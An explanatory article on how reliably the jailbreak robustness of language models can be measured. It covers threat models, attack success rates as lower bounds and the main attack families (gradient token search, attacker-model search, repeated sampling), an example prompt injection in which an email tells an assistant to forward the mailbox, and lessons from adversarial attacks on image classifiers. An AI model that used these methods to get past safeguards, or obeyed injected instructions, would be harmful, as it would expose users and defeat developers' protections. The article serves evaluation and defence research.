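# How reliably can the robustness of language models to jailbreaks be measured?

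## What does it mean to say that a model resists jailbreaks?

The jailbreak robustness of a language model is the degree to which it still refuses harmful requests when a user tries to get around its refusals. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks succeed. A low count can mean that the model is robust or that the attacks were weak, and researchers cannot tell which from the count alone.

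### Aligned models, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and the model learns abuse and dangerous instructions along with everything else. They then use instruction tuning, in which they show it tasks paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they reward it for the kind of answer that people preferred in comparisons. An aligned language model, in the narrow sense used in this literature, is one trained in this way to be helpful and to refuse requests its developer deems harmful, whether or not it has good values.

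A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output it was trained to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the system's own user, meant to circumvent restrictions on the model's output. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a request framed as role-play, and others are strings of tokens that mean nothing to a human reader.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. Suppose an assistant reads and answers its user's email, and a stranger sends a message containing an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The user is honest here, and is usually the victim. The attack can work because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, make the same distinction between a malicious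 user and a malicious third party. NIST uses the term more broadly, calling prompt injection by the user "direct" and by a third party "indirect". Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use "prompt injection" only for attacks by third parties, which is simpler.

The two threats differ in what counts as success (a harmful text in one case, often an unwanted action in the other), but in both the attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail. Evidence about how well people can measure resistance to one is therefore often relevant to the other.

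### The robustness claim

The claim that a model resists jailbreaks is too vague to test unless it specifies who the attacker is, what they ask for, and how reliably the model resists. A threat model covers the first two by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker may change. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, for instance, the attacker could write anything in the user's own messages but could not change the earlier conversation or the markers that chat software inserts between turns. The attacker therefore could not change the last tokens before the model's answer, where it is easiest to control what the model says.

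Let $G$ be the set of harmful goals, $X$ the set of inputs that the threat model allows, and $M(x)$ the model's answer to input $x$. Let $h(y, g)$ equal 1 if answer $y$ really fulfils goal $g$, and 0 otherwise. The model is robust if

$$\Pr[\,h(M(x), g) = 1\,] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every } x \in X,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is some small threshold.

The claim concerns a probability because models usually sample their answers, so that the same input can draw a refusal now and a compliant answer a minute later. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, write this probability out as a sum over all the harmful answers the model could give, up to a fixed length:

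$$\Pr[\text{harm} \mid x] = \sum_{y \,:\, h(y,g)=1} p_M(y \mid x), \qquad p_M(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The second expression is the probability of one particular answer, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model, so the probabilities below are estimated from trees of the most likely continuations. One observed refusal gives little information about $\varepsilon$. Four open models all refused 100 harmful requests when the software took the most likely token at every step, yet the estimated probability of a harmful continuation was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. The trees were only eight tokens deep, so these figures describe how answers begin.

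The more often an attacker can try, the smaller $\varepsilon$ has to be. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, an attacker who sends the same input a thousand times may have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

The function $h$ compares the answer with the attacker's original goal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, explains that a jailbreak may disguise the request so thoroughly that the disguised wording cannot be used to judge whether the answer served that goal.

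The behaviour of the model $M$ depends on its weights, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the sampling settings and the preceding conversation. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) writes the success rate as a function of the model, the attack and the model's "operational state", which most earlier studies had fixed to a plain configuration. A robustness figure measured in that configuration may not hold for the same model halfway through a long conversation.

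People who call a model "robust" also differ on what resources an attacker may use. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much trouble it causes. They would accept a defence that rests on computational difficulty, but only if the difficulty is of the cryptographic kind and can't be overcome with a few days on rented processors. Anthropic set a more modest target for its model Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. A robust model in the first sense has no harmful inputs to find, while one in the second sense may have many, provided that finding them takes more resources than most attackers will commit.

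### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

The robustness claim covers every allowed input, so one input refutes it if the probability of a harmful answer to that input is above $\varepsilon$. When answers are random, a single harmful answer shows only that this probability is above zero. The evaluator has to run the same input again to see whether it is above $\varepsilon$, which takes little compute.

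There is no comparable shortcut for showing that a model resists jailbreaks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ different strings of 20 tokens. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a well-known attack, makes roughly 256,000 queries to find a single string of that length. Its search is selective, so it does not need to try every string, but a failed search has still covered only a tiny fraction of what the threat model allows. The evaluator also cannot treat the inputs tried as a fair sample of the rest, because an attacker is looking for the worst input rather than a typical one.

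When existing attacks failed against an aligned model, Carlini and colleagues reasoned that either the model was robust or the attacks were too weak to show whether it was. Researchers studying image classifiers had already encountered this problem with defences that looked strong until someone attacked them properly. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an empirical test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

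### Attack success rate as a lower bound

The usual figure in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals on which an attack succeeded:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{goals on which the judge counted a success}}{\text{goals attempted}}.$$

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts. It stands in for $h$, which nobody can observe directly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call $h$ the "oracle" criterion and stress that evaluators want to know about the oracle but get their data from the judge.

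Set judging errors aside for a moment. Let $V$ be the true vulnerability, meaning the share of the tested goals for which at least one allowed input breaks the threshold. An attack can find such an input only where one exists, so, provided that the evaluator has confirmed each winning input by running it again,

$$\text{ASR} \le V.$$

The measured rate is a lower bound. The difference $V - \text{ASR}$ consists of the goals on which a way in existed and the attack missed it, and the ASR carries no information about how large that difference is. (A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones can push the measured rate above $V$, in which case even the lower bound fails.)

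Testing a model on more harmful goals does not show whether it would resist attacks that were not tried. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports on four families of automated attack against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, across 7,826 harmful goals. Testing that many goals gives a steady average over many kinds of harm, but a fifth family might have succeeded on any goal where all four failed.

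An invented example shows how bad this can get. Take two models, A and B, and an attack that tries 1,000 randomly chosen inputs on each of 100 harmful goals. For model A no allowed input works on any goal. For model B, one allowed input in a million works, whatever the goal. Model A scores 0 per cent, of course. On model B the attack makes 100,000 tries in all, and the chance that every one of them misses is

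$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.90.$$

So nine times out of ten both models score 0 per cent, although the true vulnerability is 0 for A and 100 per cent for B. With ten million tries per goal, the same attack would break B on practically every goal, while A would stay at zero. Real attacks do not pick inputs at random, so their numbers would differ, but the same problem remains. To interpret a score of zero, one has to know how likely the attack was to find a jailbreak if one existed.

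Real models can look much like B. None of the four models that Kapoor and colleagues tested gave a harmful answer to plainly worded requests. When the requests were wrapped in 18 stock jailbreak templates, three of the models gave harmful answers for every goal, and the fourth did so for 76.7 per cent of goals. Part of the increase comes from a more generous count, because the second test counted a goal as broken if any template ever drew a harmful answer, while the first looked at one answer per request. Still, a reader who saw only the first test would have thought all four models were robust.

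### Access and families of attack

The attacks someone can attempt depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a given output. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access by whether the model returns text alone or also scores, such as token probabilities. NIST uses "grey-box" for anything between white-box and black-box access.

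A white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack, so in principle a failed white-box attack is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed black-box one. In practice the extra access has helped less than expected, because text is made of discrete tokens and gradients are only a rough guide to which tokens to swap. Nasr and colleagues still find gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully protect a model, since attack strings found on an open model sometimes work on a closed one.

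Five families of attack account for most of the published figures:

- Gradient-guided token search, of which GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is the standard example, uses white-box access to pick promising token swaps in a short string attached to the request, and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely.
- In search by another language model, an attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer or a score for it, and revises the prompt; PAIR and TAP are two common versions.
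- Attackers trained by reinforcement learning are also language models, but here the training changes the attacker's own weights, with a reward for prompts that come closer to success.
- Repeated sampling sends the same request, or slightly altered copies of it, many times over and counts a success if any of the answers is harmful.
- Human red teams are people who try to break the model by hand, sometimes in open competitions with hundreds of entrants.

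### Who relies on the figures

Researchers who propose a defence use a low attack success rate (ASR) to show that it works. If that figure is misleadingly low, the next serious attacker will break the published defence, and by then others may have put it into products or built further research on it.

Developers have more at stake, because a release can depend on the safeguards alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is available for general use and has additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If a developer overestimates such safeguards, it has in effect given everyone the model it meant to restrict.

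Regulators and government testers mostly see a model late and briefly, and have to base their decisions on other people's failed attacks. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate how vulnerable models are to "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". A regulator that relies on an overestimate of robustness lets through a model it would otherwise have held back, and discovers the error after the model is in use.

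The events of June 2026 show how awkward that position is. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, its own staff, the US and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce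 the same demonstration.

That is the developer's account of its own product, but the dispute was at least partly about which robustness claim the release had rested on. The Amazon report refuted the claim that no allowed input gets past the safeguards, which Anthropic had never made and thought no developer could currently meet. It did not refute the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. An ASR does not help settle such a dispute, because it counts every success equally, whether the attacker obtained a routine bug report or a working weapon. According to Anthropic, governments had no agreed standard in June for when to act. The company has since published a draft scale that grades a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others could discover it.

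## How did researchers on image classifiers learn to distrust failed attacks?

Much of today's thinking about jailbreak evaluation comes from research on image classifiers. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, so nobody needs a judge to decide whether an attack worked. Even so, researchers repeatedly judged defences to be strong when they had tested them only with weak attacks. An early warning came in 2017, when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting manipulated images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the decade since as a persistent cycle of adaptive attacks breaking newly proposed defences.

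### Adversarial examples and how attacks find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. In most work on images the alteration has to be small. Let $x$ be a picture with true label $y$, and let $c(x')$ be the label that the classifier gives to an altered picture $x'$. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$D(x, x') \le r \quad \text{and} \quad c(x') \ne y,$$

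where $D$ is a measure of distance and $r$ is a limit small enough that a person would still give both pictures the same label. The usual distance is the largest change to any single colour value. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with $r = 8/255$ (about 0.031). The attacker may then move every colour value up or down by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and the pictures that satisfy this rule form a small box around the original.

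Real attackers have no reason to stay within such a box. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that this threat model is highly limited but value it because it defines robustness exactly. They also think a model that fails against attackers confined to the box will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss function $L$ that is high when the classifier is wrong, and climbs it step by step:

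$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign} \nabla L(x_k)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ moves any colour value outside the box back to its edge. The attacker repeats this step tens to thousands of times, hoping to end on a picture that the model gets wrong.

Researchers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly everywhere in the box. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). In practice, researchers run an attack and measure the share of images on which it fails. Because an attack can miss errors that exist, this share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, just as a jailbreak attack's success rate is a lower bound on vulnerability.

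### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, people who proposed a defence routinely tested it against attacks like PGD, and some defences seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a mathematical proof. In seven of the nine, the good results came from what the paper named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design left the attacker without a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples.

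Some defences disrupted the gradient with a step that has no derivative, such as rounding, or one that was numerically unstable. Others altered the image or the network at random on every run, so a gradient computed on one run was unreliable for the next. A few processed the image in a long loop, which made the gradient shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

Thermometer encoding is one such defence. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As the colour changes smoothly, the code stays the same and then jumps, so gradient ascent has no useful gradient to follow. Its inventors knew this and wrote a special attack for it, which left the model with 50 per cent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they computed the model's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed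 the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it was good enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

Researchers attacked defences that relied on randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded each image at random, and its developers had dismissed a broader attack on it as "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced the defended classifier's accuracy under attack from 32.8 per cent to zero.

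Later accounts sometimes slightly overstate how many defences were broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, for instance, says that all seven were circumvented, but Athalye and colleagues counted six complete breaks and one partial one. The partial break was of Defense-GAN, which redraws each image with a generative model before classifying it. Their attack on it succeeded only 45 per cent of the time.

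The new attacks failed to lower the accuracy claimed in two papers, both of which used adversarial training. In this method, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right label for each adversarial example found. The better-known of the two models kept 47 per cent accuracy at the usual limit, far more than most of the rival defences. The inventors of thermometer encoding reported 80 per cent when they combined their method with adversarial training. The new attack cut that to 30 per cent, so adding thermometer encoding had made the model less robust than adversarial training alone. The combined model had been trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that one. Adversarial training has held up since, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it scales poorly to larger models, protects only against the kind of change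 used in training and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Thirteen defences and their adaptive attacks

Most researchers concluded that a defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed by someone who knows how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defence papers that included such an attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from three leading conferences.

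The thirteen defences are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ideas. But they reported on every defence they picked, so they were not hiding failures. Circumventing a defence meant pushing accuracy well below the published figure, and most of the defended models were no more robust than undefended ones.

One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, deliberately made gradients hard for attackers to use, which earlier defences had done by accident. Each layer of the network keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive and make the output jump. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they saw small plateaus separated by cliffs. The gradient at a point describes only the plateau around it, so they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed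 copies of the picture, which smoothed the cliffs into a usable slope. The inventors had claimed 50 per cent accuracy under attack for the version with adversarial training, and the new attack reduced it to 0.16 per cent.

Neither that attack nor the other twelve used anything new. Tramèr and colleagues write that the tools for a proper evaluation already existed, but people had used them badly. Defenders often took an attack adapted to an earlier defence and ran it unchanged on their own. In other cases they stopped the search too soon. For example, an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks had been tested with attacks of only ten steps.

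No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people cannot automate adaptive attacks and have to fit each one to the defence by hand. If the quality of an attack depends on the skill and persistence of the person who built it, a failed adaptive attack gives readers little assurance that the defence is robust, especially when the same people built both.

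### Passive warning signs

A reader who cannot repeat the attack can still look for signs that it went wrong. Athalye and colleagues listed five, and the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues extended them into a long checklist. The central checks compare attacks whose ranking is known in advance:

- An attack that may change the picture without limit should succeed every time, because it could simply turn the picture into one of another class.
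- Raising the limit $r$ should never lower the success rate.
- An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step.
- A white-box attack should beat a black-box attack.
- Random guessing inside the box should not find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the search had stopped too early.

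A violation means that adversarial examples exist that the attack should have found but didn't. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding had reported such a violation. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack, which had full access to the defended model, reduced it only to 80 per cent.

Researchers sometimes published evidence that their attack had failed but mistook it for evidence of robustness. A defence based on error-correcting codes, another of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, still had nearly 40 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guess. The paper presented the results as evidence of genuine robustness because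 accuracy fell steeply as the limit on changes grew. Tramèr and colleagues found a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code that made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed it and changed the loss, which cut accuracy at the usual limit from the published 57 per cent to below 20. Repeated attacks from different starting points, each aimed at one wrong label at a time, cut it to below 5 per cent.

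These signs can miss a bad evaluation. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn readers not to follow it mechanically. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear red flags in the published evaluation of one of the thirteen defences, a statistical test that rejected images whose scores changed too much under random noise. The test's inventors reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of adversarial examples. An attack that reliably imitated the internal scores of an ordinary image under noise fooled the classifier every time, and the test never caught it.

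Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned part of this folklore into software. Their program watches a gradient-based attack as it runs and checks for six faults:

| Indicator | What has gone wrong | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Use a smooth stand-in for the component that causes it |
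| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image make the loss jump | Average over many random changes |
| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned another point | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving in the last steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
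| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss function |

Silent success was a common bug, since the versions of PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. On defences that others had already broken, the indicators identified the right faults. The suggested repairs to the attacks lowered robust accuracy from 95 to 1 per cent in one case and from 48 to 0 per cent in another.

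The last indicator is whether an attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation. An adversarial example certainly exists in that case and is easy to find, so a failure points to a problem with the attack. When Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six well-regarded robust models, it flagged all of them. The attack failed on all ten test images for one model and on two to five for each of the others. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That is a strong conclusion, since their rule flags an evaluation after a single failure in ten, and they did not build a better attack to show that the models' robust accuracy would fall. The result shows that the attacks could be improved, but not whether the published figures were wrong by one percentage point or by forty.

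Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may still exist even when no indicator goes off. Their program detects known faults in one kind of attack, and a new defence can make attacks fail in a way nobody has seen before.

### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that every defence needs an attack designed specifically for it. In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, asked how well defences could be evaluated without such tailored attacks. Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so evaluators cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings. It counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

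Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and its results depend heavily on that size. The improved versions start with large steps and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, they halve the step size and restart from the best picture so far.

The other improvement concerns the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When a model is extremely confident, the computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 and the gradient to zero, and PGD stops moving. A defender can cause this without making the model any more robust, by multiplying all its internal scores by a large number, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss built from the scores $z$ themselves:

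$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. A common factor cancels out of the fraction, so inflating the scores no longer helps. On one defended model, the improved PGD left 79.67 per cent accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.16 per cent with a version of the new loss.

Of the remaining two attacks, one looks for the smallest change that crosses the border between two classes, and the other, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradient. In Croce and Hein's tests, the PGD version with the new loss was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four. Each of the other three fell behind by 59 points or more on at least one model, but at least one of the four always worked well.

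Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of an attack requiring far more computation. So a fixed package of attacks that was not tailored to the individual defences gave a better estimate than nearly all of the original teams had.

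AutoAttack became the standard through RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations. Croce and colleagues kept the leaderboard reliable partly by excluding models whose gradient is generally zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation loop before answering, since standard attacks often fail on these even when the models are not robust. They also flagged entries on which AutoAttack looked unreliable and invited others to submit stronger, adaptive attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack dominated most evaluations in the recent literature by the end of 2021, but argues that changes of 8/255 are large enough for simple detectors to spot.

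Croce and Hein had offered AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack. It cut the accuracy of a model with the k-winners-take-all defence from a published 52.4 per cent to 18.5 per cent, but a reader might still have credited the defence with the remaining accuracy. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to the defence reduced accuracy to almost zero.

### An attack that has to find a planted example

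When AutoAttack fails on an image, the reason is as uncertain as it was with PGD. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing the attack itself by running it where an adversarial example certainly exists. The 2019 checklist had already advised people who invent an attack to try it on a deliberately insecure model. But an attack may work on some insecure model and still fail on the defended one. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore built an insecure model as similar as possible to the defended one.

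They call this an active test, in contrast to passive signs that a reader looks for afterwards. It relies on most classifiers having two parts. A feature extractor $\phi$ (every layer but the last) turns the image into a list of numbers, and a simple final layer, the readout, turns those numbers into scores for the classes. For each test image $x$, the test works as follows.

1. Keep the feature extractor $\phi$ of the defended model exactly as it is and discard the readout.
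2. Draw random points well inside the box around $x$ and give them, and $x$ itself, the label 0. Most of the experiments used 999 such points.
3. Draw one or more points on the boundary of the box and give them the label 1. Most of the experiments used a single point, taken from a corner.
4. Compute the features of all these points and train a new two-class readout $b$ that separates the 0s from the 1s. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
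5. Run the original attack, starting from $x$, on the new classifier $b(\phi(\cdot))$, and record whether it finds any point in the box with the label 1.
6. Let a random search try about as many points as the attack did, and record whether it finds one.

The new classifier labels $x$ as 0 and the boundary point as 1, and the boundary point lies within the attacker's limit. An adversarial example therefore exists by construction, whether or not the original model had any. The labels no longer represent the original classes, but the attack must still change the output while staying within the limit.

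Because the feature extractor is unchanged, anything in it that obstructed the attack will do so again. An obstacle in the old readout would be removed along with that readout. Zimmermann and colleagues partly correct for this by rescaling the new readout so that its scores span the same range as the old scores.

The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

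Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, so an attack has to fool the classifier and also get past the detector. In the regular version of the test, the evaluator draws new boundary points until the detector accepts them, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because the developers tuned the detector for the original task and it may hardly ever reject anything on the artificial one. The inverted version therefore reverses the detector's verdict. The evaluator plants points that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an adversarial example that is detected. An attack has to pass both versions, which it can hardly do without taking the detector into account.

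### What the active test caught and missed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, three of which used detectors. (Tramèr and colleagues also attacked thirteen defences, but only some are the same.) Eleven of the thirteen evaluations scored below 0.95. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, so the results for the other two, which nobody had broken, are more informative.

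Anindya Sarkar and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 60.15 per cent for one of them. Their attack scored 0.04, meaning it found the planted example for only 4 images in 100. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that certain layers, which rescale the network's internal values using running averages, were still updating those averages during the evaluation. As a result, the model changed while the attack searched it. They froze the averages and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The repaired attack scored 1.0, and it reduced the real defence's robust accuracy to 1 per cent or less.

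A simple calculation shows how little the original failures were worth. Suppose that the attack misses real adversarial examples as often as planted ones, and that before seeing any result one gives even odds that the model is robust on a certain image. If the attack fails on that image, the probability of robustness becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.96} \approx 0.51.$$

A failed attack with a score of 0.04 is therefore almost no evidence. With a score of 0.99, the same failure would raise the probability to 99 per cent. The assumption is generous, since real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones, but the comparison shows why a score is useful.

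The other unbroken defence was a detector by Puyudi Yang and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 99 per cent. Yang and colleagues' attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the features of a normal picture. This new attack scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy to below 12 per cent.

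The low score did not prove that the defence was weak in either case. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof, in which a reader may point out an error without knowing whether the theorem is false. A failed test removes the evidence that a defence is robust, but showing that it isn't robust still requires a successful attack.

Two flawed evaluations passed the active test. In the one by Sanchari Sen and colleagues, the attack worked, but they had called it with the wrong label. It tried to move each picture away from the label the model had given it, rather than from the true one. When the model had been wrong to begin with, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The active test checks the attack separately from the rest of the evaluation, using an artificial classifier that is always right about its starting image. The two labels are therefore the same,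 so the test could not reveal the error.

The other flawed evaluation that passed the test, by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, did so because the test was too easy. Random search found the planted example for more than three quarters of the images, so a high score there is little evidence that the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues had already used 9,999 inside points for this defence, ten times the usual number, but they suspect that the test needed many more.

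Since all thirteen original evaluations were flawed, the experiment cannot show how often the test would reject a sound one. One hint is that four of the improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but still failed the test. For at least one of the four, the attack's developers had said that it could be improved, so the low score may well be right. These cases also show that the test matters only for interpreting attacks that fail, because an adversarial example is still an adversarial example however clumsy the search that found it.

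### Setting the difficulty

The evaluator chooses how hard the test is, so the score depends partly on that choice. Adding inside points with the label 0 makes the planted example harder to find, and adding boundary points with the label 1 makes it easier. The evaluator can also move the readout's dividing line towards the planted point, so that only a tiny region around it counts as a success.

Zimmermann and colleagues tried the last of these on a defence that three attacks had broken to different degrees. The strongest attack, which had cut the real model's accuracy to 0.71 per cent, kept a perfect score as moving the line made the test harder. The scores of the two weaker attacks, which had left accuracy at 8.16 and 32.32 per cent, dropped. The harder test therefore separated good attacks from mediocre ones, at least on this defence. But if the test is too hard, finding the planted example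 may be more difficult than breaking the real defence, and an adequate attack will fail the test.

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack scores close to 1. If no setting allows this, the attack has failed. Almost any attack can score well when the setting is easy enough, so they also compare it with a random search at the chosen setting. The attack passes only if it scores much higher than the random search. They give no figure for how much higher, so two evaluators could disagree about the same attack.

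The construction also depends on the model's architecture. It suits classifiers with a simple final layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to two defences with other kinds of readout, but they expect it to be difficult or impossible for some designs, such as classifiers built on generative models. They advise people with unusual defences to devise their own active test. A language model would also need its own test, because it does not sort its inputs into classes and there is no box of harmless variations around a prompt.

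## Do attacks on language models find solutions that are known to exist?

Carlini and colleagues ran two leading text attacks on three open models and mostly failed against the aligned one. They could not tell whether that model was robust or the attacks were weak, so in 2023 they built a test from problems that were certain to have a solution.

### Two attacks that mostly failed

The attacks were ARCA and GBDA, and both need white-box access. ARCA replaces the attacker's tokens one position at a time, using gradients to shortlist candidates and keeping those that make the target output more likely. GBDA gives each position a probability distribution over the vocabulary, adjusts it by gradient descent and then samples tokens from it. Carlini and colleagues let each attack add 30 tokens to a user's message in a harmless conversation. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained a chosen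 toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

Against Vicuna, a chat model with safety training, ARCA succeeded 8 per cent of the time at best and GBDA 1 per cent. Against GPT-2, an older model not trained to chat or to refuse, ARCA reached 84 per cent. Vicuna's safety training may not explain the difference, because ARCA also failed on most attempts against a version of LLaMA that was trained to chat but had no alignment or safety training. When the attacker's tokens came before the user's question rather than after it, ARCA succeeded on only 2 per cent of attempts against LLaMA, compared with 6 per cent against Vicuna.

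### Test cases built by brute force

To settle the matter, Carlini and colleagues adapted the active test of Zimmermann and colleagues to text. They did not alter the model to plant a solution. Instead they looked for rare outputs that it already produced, by trying enormous numbers of inputs:

1. Draw a short piece of text $p$ from Wikipedia.
2. Put a sequence $s$ of a few tokens in front of it and record which token the model produces next. Repeat this for every possible sequence of that length, or for a random million if there are too many.
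3. Keep $p$ if the model nearly always gives the same next token but occasionally gives another.
4. Make the rarest of these outputs the target $q$. At least one sequence that produces it is now known.
5. Run the attack, which has to find a sequence $s'$ that makes the model produce $q$ when placed in front of $p$. Any such sequence counts, whether or not it is the one that the brute-force search found.

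Their example is the word "Barack", after which a model writes "Obama" almost regardless of the preceding text. But if that text opens a square bracket just before the name, the model will probably close the bracket instead. An attack that has to make the model write the closing bracket therefore has a solution, though not an obvious one.

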